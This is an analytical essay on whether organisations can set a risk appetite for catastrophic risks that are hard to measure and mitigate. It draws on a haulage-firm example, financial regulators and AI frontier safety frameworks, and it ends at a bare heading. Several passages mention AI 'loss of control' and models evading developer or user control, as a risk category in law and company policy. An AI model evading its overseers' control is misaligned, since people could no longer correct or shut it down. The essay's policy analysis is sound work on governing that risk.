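# Setting a risk appetite for catastrophic risks that are hard to measure and hard to mitigate

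## What is a risk appetite?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk appetite as the "amount and type of risk that an organization is willing ...". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), the Indian edition of ISO's vocabulary, uses the same wording. Because the definition includes the type of risk, a firm can accept a lot of risk in one area and little in another. "Pursue" covers risks that an organisation takes to achieve its aims, while "retain" covers risks that it did not seek but keeps anyway, often because removing them does not seem worth the expense. Companies, banks and government departments put their risk appetite in writing so that staff know how much risk they can take before they have to ask somebody.

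In 2011, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, found that workable risk appetite frameworks were not yet common. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) gives banks especially detailed guidance. An ordinary company's risk appetite statement mostly covers familiar problems, such as bad debts, late suppliers and staff who leave. It is much less obvious whether an organisation can set an appetite for a catastrophe when it cannot estimate the probability well and its safeguards may fail. One example is an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

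### The terms, in one haulage firm

Suppose a haulage firm has forty lorries and could lose £10 million before going bankrupt. Its directors might write down the following (the figures are invented).

| Term | Meaning | The haulage firm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | The most loss an organisation could bear and still survive | £10 million |
| Risk appetite | The amount and type of risk it is willing to take or keep in pursuit of its aims | Losses of up to £2 million in the worst year out of twenty; no appetite for fraud |
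| Risk tolerance | The boundary, for one specified risk, that it says it will not exceed | £500,000 a year in crash losses |
| Risk threshold | A limit that gives the probability of a harm of a given severity | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a crash that costs £5 million |
| Capability threshold | A limit that names something an AI model can do, as a stand-in for risk | Nearest equivalent: any lorry with an engine that can push it past 90 km/h gets a speed limiter before it leaves the depot |

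A firm's risk appetite is smaller than its capacity, and its tolerances divide the appetite among individual risks. The directors are willing to put £2 million of the £10 million at stake, leaving £8 million in case they have misjudged something. They allocate £500,000 of the £2 million to crashes, £1 million to unpaid bills and £500,000 to fuel prices. They add up the three amounts without assuming that a good year for one risk will offset a bad year for another, because a recession or an oil shock could hit several at once. The Financial Stability Board also asks banks to consider how risks compound when setting limits.

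Risk thresholds and capability thresholds are ways to write down a boundary. Small crashes happen often enough for the firm to total the bills each December and compare them with £500,000. It has never had a £5 million crash, so the yearly total is little help in judging that risk, and the directors use a probability instead. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £5 million averages only £5,000 a year, but the firm would still lose half its capacity in the crash. The risk threshold therefore needs to include both the probability and the severity.

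But we can't see a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm by looking at a lorry, whereas we can measure its speed. A capability threshold is a limit on something observable that tends to go with the probability of harm, rather than on the probability itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly set their limits this way. It criticises this approach because a capability mainly shows that a harm is possible, and often leaves out things that make it likely, such as who is trying to cause it. A lorry's speed has the same limitation, since a fast lorry poses little danger on an empty road.

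Writers on risk define these terms differently. ISO defines "tolerance" as an organisation's readiness to bear the risk left over after it has acted, which is closer to an attitude than to a threshold, and its vocabulary has no entry for capacity. The Financial Stability Board avoids "tolerance" and uses "appetite" and "limits" instead. It places a bank's capacity at the point where the bank would breach its capital or liquidity requirements or its obligations to customers, which can happen well before the bank fails. The *Risk Appetite Explained Guide* from Airmic, the British association of risk managers, and Boultwood and Duncan's *ERM and Risk Appetite* (2025), on enterprise risk management, both use the narrower sense of tolerance in the table, a maximum for one particular risk. This sense is more useful for judging whether somebody has crossed a threshold.

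### From statement to response

In the Financial Stability Board's scheme, the directors approve the appetite statement, which they develop with the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer. Those three executives turn it into limits for each part of the business and each kind of risk. The chief risk officer monitors exposures against the limits, independently of the business lines. A manager who exceeds a limit has to report it promptly. If the breach could push the whole bank past its appetite, the chief risk officer reports it to the chief executive and the directors. The bank also needs a policy for telling its supervisor about serious breaches. Internal auditors check whether these procedures are followed. At some institutions, senior managers approve the statement and the directors only "note" it. In the Financial Stability Board's experience, directors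 who approve the statement themselves tend to understand it better.

Monitoring depends on indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for a risk or for the strength of a safeguard. Boultwood and Duncan give an example with fictitious numbers, the share of staff who leave in a year. The directors approve a range of 2% to 5%. In 2020 the figure moves outside that range, the risk manager proposes a remedy, and senior managers fund a programme that brings it back inside, which completes the cycle. This indicator is backward-looking, because the staff have already left by the time it crosses 5%. Boultwood and Duncan would prefer indicators that predict, but they concede that many organisations have only backward-looking ones. This matters little for staff turnover, because the firm survives a bad year and can improve in the next.

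Airmic draws the same process as a scale on which risk rises over time. Up to 2, the organisation is below its appetite. Between 2 and 6, it is within its appetite and watches its indicators. Between 6 and 8, it is over its limit and must take corrective action. Above 8, it has exceeded its capacity and is in a crisis. The range from 6 to 8 is important because the organisation can still act before it reaches a crisis. A haulage firm whose crash costs rise gradually will spend months in that range, but a risk that arrives all at once may pass through it too quickly for anyone to respond.

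The response to a breach is less mechanical than the scale suggests. In Boultwood and Duncan's cycle, senior leaders first ask whether the risk is treatable. If it is, they can avoid, transfer, mitigate, accept or even increase it. If there is no treatment, or if the leaders think they can tolerate the risk for a while, they must formally accept it and raise their appetite to match. The cycle therefore lets leaders close the gap between a risk and its limit by raising the limit instead of reducing the risk.

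### Risk before and after safeguards

Any figure for a risk depends on whether it accounts for safeguards. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose the haulage firm's chance of a £5 million crash would be 1 in 200 a year with no precautions, and speed limiters reduce it to 1 in 2,000. The inherent risk is five times the directors' threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the residual risk is half the threshold, so the firm is within its limit if these estimates are right.

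But the residual figure is only as accurate as the firm's knowledge of its limiters. If the limiters work on only half of the fleet, the true chance is about 1 in 360, nearly three times the threshold, and the firm's records could look exactly the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO's vocabulary notes that controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect" and that residual risk can include unidentified risks.

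Many AI developers instead assess marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. The haulage firm would be doing the same if it defended a new lorry as hardly more dangerous than a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers choose different baselines and that these baselines shift as the technology advances, so each increase can look small while the total risk grows.

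### A business word for a safety problem

The term "appetite" comes from business, where people take risks because they expect to gain from them. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Airmic calls a certain level of risk a precondition for staying in business. The staff-turnover example sets a minimum as well as a maximum, so a firm that loses too few people is also outside its limits. Setting a minimum for fatal crashes would be odd, since they bring no benefit.

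When safety engineers speak of acceptable or tolerable risk, they mean the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a standard for safety work, uses this narrower definition. Ziosi and colleagues give it priority over ISO's general guidelines because protecting life is the main objective for frontier AI. A common rule in safety work is to reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Aviation and nuclear regulators also set numerical limits on the risk they will accept.

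The two vocabularies overlap more than this suggests. The haulage directors have no appetite for crashes, but they want deliveries, and deliveries carry a risk of crashes. When they choose how much to drive, they also choose how much crash risk to keep, whatever they call it. Boultwood and Duncan suggest that a large bank could have zero tolerance for the death of a worker, since nothing in a bank's work requires it. A haulage firm with literally zero tolerance would have to stop driving. The word "appetite" does imply that whoever sets the limit also stands to gain from the activity, and with catastrophic risks much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the matter.

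### Catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could, in one incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, written before enactment, is more exact about the model's role: it must "materially contribute" to the harm. This wording matters when a person carries out the attack and the model only helps. Goodwin notes that the definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly accessible.

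OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same two figures as thresholds for systemic risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, though Blockport mentions only deaths and not injuries. More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident is therefore a reasonable working definition of "catastrophic". But this definition sets only a minimum, so it could include both a single airliner crash and a pandemic that killed millions. A limit that treats the two alike will probably be too strict for the crash or too lax for the pandemic. Because the definition requires a single incident, it also excludes harm that builds up slowly over many small events.

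For AI, the two most important routes to such an incident are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for instance in a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists four dangerous capabilities under SB 53, which fit fairly well into these two categories. Helping to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is misuse, and evading the control of a developer or user is loss of control. The other two, conducting a cyber attack and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, could be either, depending on whether a person directed the system to do it.

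Some laws and company policies address loss of control separately from other risks. California's Labor Code (as published by FindLaw) counts "loss of control of a foundation model causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident. OpenAI has a separate set of risk tiers for loss of control, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for it, as well as for weapons and cyber operations.

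### Two candidate prerequisites

The cycle of limit, indicator and response seems to need a way to detect and correct breaches. The Financial Stability Board wants limits to be measurable because a bank could otherwise exceed its capacity without knowing it. It also wants directors to satisfy themselves that managers have the means to act in time and, where necessary, to mitigate exposures near or above a limit. If nobody can tell whether the haulage firm is above or below 1 in 1,000, the threshold gives no one a reason to act on any particular day. If the firm could tell, but had no limiters, training or safer routes, its directors could only stop the lorries or raise the limit.

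That suggests two conditions that a risk might have to meet before an organisation sets an appetite for it.

For a risk to be measurable, the organisation would need to be able to estimate or observe it well enough to tell whether the stated limit has been breached. This does not require a precise number. The Financial Stability Board accepts qualitative assessment for risks such as damage to reputation, and Airmic recommends qualitative boundaries for risks that are difficult to quantify.

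For a risk to be partially mitigable, some action short of giving up the activity would have to lower the probability or severity of the harm. The action does not have to remove the risk or even bring it under the limit. ISO counts a decision not to start or continue an activity as a way of treating a risk, but if that were enough, practically any risk that an organisation creates would qualify, since it could always stop. Insurance does not count either, at least where the harm falls on other people, because a firm's policy on its lorries pays the firm and does nothing for the people they hit. Ziosi and colleagues likewise leave risk transfer and acceptance out of what they call mitigation.

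A risk can meet one condition and fail the other. An organisation might have a good estimate of a risk but no way to reduce it except by stopping the activity that causes it, or it might have safeguards that clearly help against a risk whose size nobody knows. If the appetite statement covers only risks that meet both conditions, the organisation has to handle these risks by some other means.

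## Does a risk have to be measurable before an appetite can be set for it?

"Measurable" can mean at least four things. An organisation may be able to give a risk a single probability, place the probability within a range, rank the risk against others, or track an indicator that tends to rise and fall with it. A risk with no credible probability can still have a useful indicator. An organisation that leaves unmeasurable risks out of its appetite statement could therefore exclude very few risks, or nearly all the catastrophic ones, depending on which meaning it uses.

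### Four senses of "measurable"

The haulage firm could write a different limit for each sense.

| What the firm has | The limit it can write | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A point probability | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a £5 million crash | The estimate rises above 1 in 1,000 |
| A bounded range, such as 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500 | The same figure, plus a rule about which end of the range has to stay below it | The chosen end rises above 1 in 1,000 |
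| A ranking of routes from safest to most dangerous | No new route more dangerous than the mountain road the firm already uses | The firm opens a route that it ranks above the mountain road |
| An observable indicator, such as days since a brake inspection | No lorry leaves the depot more than 60 days after its last inspection | A lorry leaves on day 61 |

If the directors have a single figure for the probability, they can compare the risk directly with their threshold. But the firm has never had a £5 million crash, so nobody can tell from its own records whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500, and an exact figure may hide how little anyone knows.

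A range is more honest than a single figure, but it can leave unclear whether the firm is over its threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the chance is somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, the firm could be at a fifth of its threshold or at twice its threshold. The directors have to decide which end of the range to use before they can call anything a breach. If they had set the threshold at 1 in 100, the same estimate would have been good enough, because the whole range is below it. So whether a risk is measurable depends partly on where the threshold is.

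A ranking can stop the firm from taking risks worse than those it already takes, but it doesn't show how bad those are. If the mountain road is far more dangerous than anyone thinks, the firm will approve other very dangerous routes because they compare well with it. A ranking also doesn't show the total risk. Ten routes that are each slightly safer than the mountain road could together be much more dangerous than that road alone.

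Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, used a ranking of this kind. It sorted AI models into safety levels, with chess programs and other narrow systems at level 1 and models with dangerous capabilities at level 3 and above. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the levels as an ordinal scale, meaning that a higher level indicates more risk but not how much more. Such a scale needs to be valid, so that the levels follow the real risk, and reliable, so that different evaluators put the same model at the same level. The 2023 policy had not yet worked out the details of level 4 and above, so a developer could not use it to tell whether a model had reached those levels.

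An indicator makes breaches easy to spot, but it can fail to track the risk. A lorry may be within the speed limit and have newly inspected brakes, for example, but still be dangerous because its driver is exhausted.

### A ranking in the wrong order

Organisations often score their risks for likelihood and severity and rank them on a matrix. Tattam (2019), writing in the magazine *Enterprise Risk*, considers labels such as high, medium and low inadequate because people interpret them differently. A firm could solve that problem by defining each band in numbers. But Louis Anthony Cox pointed out in 2008 that a matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

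Suppose the haulage firm scores each risk from 1 to 3 for likelihood and from 1 to 3 for severity, then multiplies the two scores (the figures are again invented).

| | Cargo theft | Depot fire |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 12% | 0.9% |
| Likelihood score | 3 (over 10%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Loss if it happens | £120,000 | £9 million |
| Severity score | 2 (£100,000 to £1 million) | 3 (over £1 million) |
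| Matrix score | 6 | 3 |
| Average loss per year | £14,400 | £81,000 |

Theft scores twice as high as fire, although the expected loss from fire is more than five times as large. This happens because the bands are uneven. Theft is about 13 times as likely as fire and sits two likelihood bands higher, but a fire costs 75 times as much as a theft and sits only one severity band higher. The top severity band also has no ceiling, so a £900 million fire would still score 3.

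Directors who worked down the list would buy better locks before they bought sprinklers, even though the fire would use up nine-tenths of the firm's capacity. They could redraw the bands to correct this pair, but other pairs near the new edges would then be in the wrong order. Catastrophic risks are especially likely to be misranked because they tend to combine a very low probability with a severity far beyond the start of the top band. The mistake is visible here only because the table gives the underlying figures, so a firm that uses a matrix because it lacks those figures would not notice it.

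### The case for requiring measurement

The Institute of Risk Management's *Risk Appetite & Tolerance* (2011) insists that a risk appetite must be measurable, because statements about it may otherwise become "empty and vacuous". The Institute, a professional body for risk managers, wrote it for British directors after the financial crisis. It observes that most British banks should have had a defined appetite before the crisis, and that none of them would have said it wanted to collapse.

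A limit has little influence on what people do if nobody can be caught breaking it. Suppose the haulage directors declare a "low appetite for dangerous driving", and a depot manager has a late delivery and a tired driver. Nobody could show afterwards that sending him exceeded the appetite, and she couldn't use it to defend keeping him back. The delivery has a price and a deadline, so she will probably send him. If the directors had instead set a limit of nine hours' driving a day, she could check the driver's log, and so could an auditor the next morning.

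The Institute of Risk Management wants risk data to be as reliable as a company's accounts. It complains that much risk management uses little or no data, and says that organisations working this way cannot keep their risks within an appetite set in advance. OpenAI has applied a similar test to catastrophic risks by making "measurable" one of its criteria for tracking them.

But the Institute's requirement is less strict than it sounds. It doesn't recommend any one method, and for everyday operations it suggests indicators of risks and controls instead of probabilities. One of its examples of a tolerance is a refusal to deal with certain types of customer. A firm can check whether a salesman has signed one up without knowing how risky those customers are. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar example of a safety goal, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Engineers can check a design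 against that goal one component at a time, without knowing how often any component fails. The nine-hour limit is similar because the log records hours, not the chance of a crash. In all three cases, people can observe a breach of the limit without having measured the risk.

Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu object to this flexibility in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'* (2019), because they think that accepting many methods of measurement avoids the harder question of what to measure. An organisation could count only its financial losses, or include damage to its reputation or losses to other people. It could also try to allow for reckless managers whom nobody dares to challenge. For catastrophic risks, this choice could change the answer completely. If the haulage firm measured only its own losses, for example, it would count a crash that killed fifty strangers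 mainly as a legal expense.

### What happens to risks without a number

Suppose the firm starts to carry industrial solvents, and the shortest road runs beside a reservoir. The directors can't estimate the chance of a spill that poisons the water, so they leave it out of the appetite statement. A depot manager can then send one tanker a year past the reservoir, or a hundred, without asking anybody. But he has a limit on fuel costs, and the reservoir road saves fuel. As he sends more tankers that way, every figure the directors receive improves.

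If asked, the directors would probably say that they had almost no appetite for poisoning a reservoir. But because they left that risk out when they set their appetite, their managers can take as much of it as they like. The main argument against requiring a risk to be measurable is that an excluded risk has no limit, while people work to improve the figures that the directors do see.

The Financial Stability Board takes a different approach with banks, and wants their appetite statements to cover risks that are harder to quantify, including reputation, conduct, money laundering and unethical practices. The draft principles that the Financial Stability Board (2013) put out for comment proposed qualitative statements for risks that are difficult to measure. The final version asks more broadly for qualitative statements to complement the numbers. These statements have to explain why the bank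 takes or avoids a type of risk, and include some kind of boundary or indicator so that the risk can be monitored.

The Board chooses which risks to include by how much they matter to the bank, then requires the limits to be measurable. Supervisors should also ask banks about any material risk that the framework doesn't deal with adequately, which would make little sense if a bank could leave out a risk because it was hard to measure. Including such risks is difficult in practice, however, because the Board also says that limits should not be ambiguous or subjective. "We treat customers fairly" would fail that test, but "We do not sell credit insurance to people who cannot claim on it" would pass even though it contains no probability.

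Even the Institute of Risk Management asks directors whether they are addressing all the relevant risks or only those that their processes can capture. It is particularly worried about what the risk writer Keith Smith calls fast-clockspeed risks, which can do harm soon after they are first noticed. Organisations usually have less data about these risks and less chance to analyse them beforehand. The Institute suspects that many organisations concentrate on slower risks. Strictly requiring risks to be measurable would make this worse, because it would exclude those that leave the least time to improvise.

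Whether an appetite makes sense without a number also depends on what people mean by risk. In *On the Meaning and Use of the Risk Appetite Concept*, Aven (2013) notes that some writers would rather do without the concept. He defends it, "suitably interpreted", and argues that some definitions of risk support it better than others. The definitions he considers range from those based on expected values and probabilities to those based on uncertainty.

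If risk means expected loss, the directors can't calculate the risk of a spill into the reservoir without knowing its probability, so they have nothing to compare with their appetite. But if risk includes uncertainty about what could happen, they can decide how much uncertainty they will accept. For example, they could refuse to carry any cargo until somebody has studied the worst spill it could cause. An auditor could easily check this limit by asking to see the study.

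### Appetite as a thermostat

Michael Power criticises measurement more generally in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), which is aimed at enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks within one framework. He thinks an impoverished idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a blogger's summary of the essay, says the usual cycle of limit, indicator and response works like a thermostat.

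Power doubts that organisations have an agreed target for risk or a reliable way to measure it. Different groups want different amounts of risk. A sales team will accept more than the auditors, and a bank will often accept more than its regulator. The measurements are also incomplete, because they treat each part of a business separately and miss the risks that come from connections between the parts. For example, every department in a bank could be within its limits while all of them depended on the same fragile market.

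Power also thinks the paperwork can do harm, because staff who spend their days producing audit trails feel they have dealt with risk and have less time to imagine what else could go wrong. He prefers what he calls "risk appetizing", a continuing process in which people with different values argue about which risks to take. They could use scenario exercises, in which specialists from several fields trace where a decision might lead. He expects the process to be uncomfortable and thinks the discomfort is useful.

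Power's argument is persuasive about what measurements leave out, but discussion alone wouldn't help the depot manager. The haulage directors could spend a day on scenarios and agree that tankers near reservoirs worry them, but until they write something down about routes, he won't know whether he can send one tonight. Power seems to allow for this, since he says his approach would not exclude the technical idea of appetite. He objects to relying on metrics alone. His essay interprets the crisis but doesn't compare banks that used metrics heavily with banks that didn't.

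Marshall and colleagues, who also argue mostly from theory, do not reply to Power directly but share many of his doubts. They warn that a limit may backfire. People who feel that a rule has made them safer sometimes take more risk elsewhere, so managers under a tight limit may look for risks it doesn't cover. Staff may also enforce a limit loosely if they don't trust how it is measured, and small breaches can then become normal. They still conclude that risk appetite is a valuable tool, provided that organisations develop it as a way to change behaviour.

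### Evidence from Australian finance

Two Australian regulators have examined what happens when firms set appetites for risks that they measure badly.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank in August 2017. APRA (2018) says it acted because a series of incidents had damaged the bank's reputation. They included a lawsuit over repeated breaches of anti-money laundering law, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). The inquiry's three-member panel used interviews with directors and executives, a staff survey, focus groups and committee papers.

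The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid closer attention to financial risks, which are easier to measure, than to operational and compliance risks. APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) describes one committee of senior managers that met weekly about credit risk and another that met monthly about market, liquidity and funding risks. No executive committee oversaw operational and compliance risks, and they became a regular item for the top executives only in October 2017. The bank's measurements of these risks were imprecise, so the directors depended on a few people to decide what to tell them. Internal auditors had found serious weaknesses in the bank's defences against money laundering long before March 2016, when the executives first responded together.

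This is what critics of measurement would expect, but the panel also blamed complacency about the bank's strong profits and executives' reluctance to challenge each other, so better measurements might not have been enough.

The bank had an appetite for IT risk, and after a review by the regulator in late 2016 it acknowledged that it was outside that appetite. The same review found that neither the executives nor the directors had a clear view of the state of the bank's systems. External auditors had reported weak controls over user access as early as 2012, and the bank had still not fully fixed them by the time of the inquiry. For data risk, the bank had no clear appetite statement, according to a paper given to the directors in August 2017, and its executive committee on data governance had been inactive since late 2016. So the bank managed both risks badly, one with a limit that it monitored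 poorly and the other with no clear limit. The regulator raised the bank's minimum capital by A$1 billion.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces directors' duties, then examined a wider group of seven large financial firms in its *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019). AICD's *ASIC urges companies to better manage non-financial risk* (2019) lists them as the four biggest banks, AMP, IAG and IOOF. ASIC obtained more than 29,000 documents and interviewed 60 directors and officers. It concentrated on compliance risk, the risk of penalties or losses from breaking laws and codes.

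ASIC found that managers operated outside the risk appetites their directors had approved "for months or years at a time". Measurements of non-financial risks were less mature than those of financial risks, and often gave directors an unrepresentative picture. But poor measurement doesn't fully explain the breaches, because directors had tacitly accepted them for years, and so must have had some idea that they existed. An organisation can therefore detect that it has exceeded a measurable limit and still do nothing.

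The regulator asked for better indicators, including some that give early warning, and for directors to hold managers to the limits. It did not suggest removing compliance risk from appetite statements. Its evidence can't show directly that keeping compliance risk in is better, because it didn't compare these firms with others that had left it out. The seven firms may also not be typical, because the regulator picked large firms after a public inquiry exposed serious misconduct in the industry. But the regulator could establish that managers had spent years outside the appetite only because the directors had written one down before they could measure the risk properly.

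## Does a risk have to be at least partly mitigable?

Directors who learn that a risk is over its limit need to be able to do something about it. The UK government's *Orange Book* (2004), a guide to risk management for public bodies, lists four options: terminate the activity, treat the risk, transfer it or tolerate it. Other guides mostly call these avoiding, reducing, sharing and accepting a risk. A risk is at least partly mitigable if the organisation can reduce it. Otherwise, the organisation can only stop the activity, pay somebody else to bear the loss, or accept the risk, and it isn't obvious what an appetite statement would add.

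### Avoid, reduce, share, accept

The haulage firm whose solvent tankers pass the reservoir avoids the risk of a spill if it gives up the solvent contract. It reduces the risk if it buys stronger tanks, which make a spill less likely, or keeps floating barriers at the water's edge, which make a spill less harmful. It shares the risk if it buys insurance or hires another company to do the driving. It accepts the risk if it carries on as before, perhaps with a plan for the clean-up.

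Sending the tankers by a longer road is harder to classify. The firm stops using the reservoir road but keeps the solvent business, so the change counts as avoidance or reduction depending on how broadly the directors define the activity. When a risk looks impossible to mitigate, that may be true of only one way of doing the job.

Some organisations have fewer than four options. The UK government's 2004 *Orange Book* warns that government often can't terminate an activity, since the state does some things because they are too risky for anyone else. The current edition recommends avoidance only "if feasible". The 2004 edition also allows a department to tolerate a risk that is not tolerable if the department can do little about it, or if action would cost too much for the benefit. A department that "tolerates" a risk may therefore have weighed it and chosen to keep it, or may have had no choice.

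### Risks that "must be accepted"

Brenda Boultwood, then the International Monetary Fund's director of risk management, thinks organisations should plan for risks they can't treat. In *When Developing a Risk Appetite, Don't Forget Untreatable Risks* (2021), an article for GARP, an association of risk professionals, she writes: "When a risk cannot be mitigated, insured or abandoned, it must be accepted." She wants directors to work through scenarios and then accept such risks in advance, so that they can't later claim they had no idea.

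The reasoning seems sound if only one option remains, but whether the others are really unavailable varies a lot across the risks that Boultwood calls untreatable.

Tail risks are ones that seem too remote to justify spending money on them. An organisation could treat many of these but has decided not to, often based on a probability it can't estimate well. Unmonitored risks are ones that managers could look for now but choose not to, such as a contractor sending emails to an unsecured account.

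Boultwood uses the term "binomial outcome risks" for missions that are inherently likely to go wrong and whose investors know this, including space flights, driverless cars and vaccine development. The company could still abandon the mission, and driverless cars can also hit pedestrians, who are not usually investors. Contagion risks arise when several breakdowns happen at once and cause a large failure. She describes each breakdown as separately treatable, so fixing some of them should make the large failure less likely.

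Unknown risks come closest to being untreatable, because nobody can design a safeguard against something they haven't thought of. They include "black swans", major events that seem obvious only afterwards. Boultwood's examples are the attacks of September 11, the dot-com bubble, the 2008 financial crisis, Brexit and COVID-19. But she says these events are not inherently unpredictable, and general preparations such as cash reserves would help with several of them.

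So "untreatable" often means too expensive to treat, unexamined or central to the business. Boultwood's later articles are more explicit. *ERM: Risk Treatment* (Boultwood and Ellis, 2025) calls a risk untreatable if the organisation's strategy requires it or the organisation cannot influence it. Boultwood and Duncan add budget constraints and mandates to these criteria. These definitions put an earthquake in the same category as a risky product that the directors could cancel.

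### Inescapable hazards and created hazards

Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, separate the two. External risks, such as natural disasters and political upheavals, come from events that a company can't prevent. Strategy risks are ones that it takes voluntarily in the hope of a return. (They also have a category for preventable risks, such as bribery, which bring no strategic benefit and which companies should generally try to eliminate.)

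Boultwood's argument holds for hazards that an organisation can't escape. The 2004 *Orange Book* gives the example of terrorism, which many public bodies have to live with and can only plan for. Declaring that it has no appetite for terrorism doesn't make a ministry less likely to be attacked. But it can usefully decide how much disruption it could bear, and so how many spare offices and backup systems it needs. Most inescapable hazards are partly mitigable in this way, because preparation reduces the damage even when nothing reduces the chance of the event.

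Her argument doesn't carry over to a hazard that the organisation creates. Kaplan and Mikes write that BP chose to drill miles down in the Gulf of Mexico despite the danger because the oil and gas were so valuable. Even if no safeguard had existed, BP could have left the oil where it was. Strictly, Boultwood's sentence is consistent with this, since it applies only to risks that an organisation cannot abandon. Directors make a mistake when they assume that they cannot abandon a risk because their strategy requires it.

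An appetite for a created risk that nobody can mitigate therefore becomes a rule on whether to proceed. The Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), written for British public bodies, explains how such a rule differs from an ordinary limit. It asks organisations to specify whether an appetite applies to inherent or residual risk. Organisations with an appetite for residual risk can take decisions with uncertain outcomes, but they need assurance that they can keep the risk to the stated level. Those that want to avoid inherent risk will probably have to avoid any decision that involves uncertainty. Without working safeguards, inherent and residual risk are the same, so the directors only have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

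Rules of this kind already exist. Kaplan and Mikes report that at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a board of independent experts sets aside reserves of money and time for each part of a project. A simple extension of an earlier mission might need a reserve of 10% to 20%, and a component that has never worked even on Earth might need 50% to 75%. The laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that couldn't cover their reserves. It can apply this rule without knowing the probability that a mission will fail.

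For AI, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes a recommendation that developers should not deploy a model if they can't mitigate its severe risks with enough confidence. Such a rule needs a clear trigger, because otherwise people who want to proceed can always argue that the mitigation is sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promise to pause if it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", and recommends tying the promise to explicit thresholds so that the decision to pause is unambiguous.

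Boultwood seems comfortable with rules that require an organisation to stop. In *ERM: An Antidote to Financial Vulgarity* (2026), she writes that a proper risk appetite framework can make clear when "no" is the right answer.

### When rivals create the same risk

If the haulage firm gives up the solvent contract, a competitor may take it and drive the same road. The firm will no longer contribute to the risk, but the people who drink from the reservoir may be no safer.

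Several economic models of AI development examine this problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose how fast to develop their technology, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety work. If one firm pauses, the other can keep advancing the frontier. But a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to want both to slow down.

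*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much one lab can reduce the industry's risk of catastrophe by cutting its own research. In the model, every lab starts by putting 50% of its resources into research, and the risk is 75%. When one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals also cut theirs, to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what it would be if every lab had to make the same cut. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a firm can reduce a shared risk by stopping, though not remove it.

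Rivals also limit how long a firm can wait for better safeguards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that must keep the monthly chance of losing control of its AI below a ceiling while delaying no milestone by more than 12 months, about the time a rival might need to catch up. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. At Gan's central estimate of how productive that research is, this would take at least 17.2 months even if the lab used all its computing power for it. The lab has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as estimated, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

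Gan bases the scenario on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that nobody has measured how much protection comes from safety research. So the lab can't tell beforehand whether waiting a year would make the risk mitigable.

A firm could make its rule for when to proceed depend on what other firms do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a proposal in which AI developers each sign an agreement with the same outside auditor. If any developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all of them pause certain research. Competition law may be an obstacle because the arrangement could work like an agreement to restrict output. However, a legally required pause would not violate competition law.

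Without a regulator or an agreement between firms, each firm can use its rivals as an excuse to treat a risk it creates as inescapable. If ten hauliers each say that somebody else would drive past the reservoir anyway, all ten will accept the risk of a spill as unavoidable, even though any spill would come from one of their own tankers. A firm can at least set an appetite for its own contribution to the risk, which it controls, and leave the total to a regulator or an agreement.

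### The case for requiring mitigation

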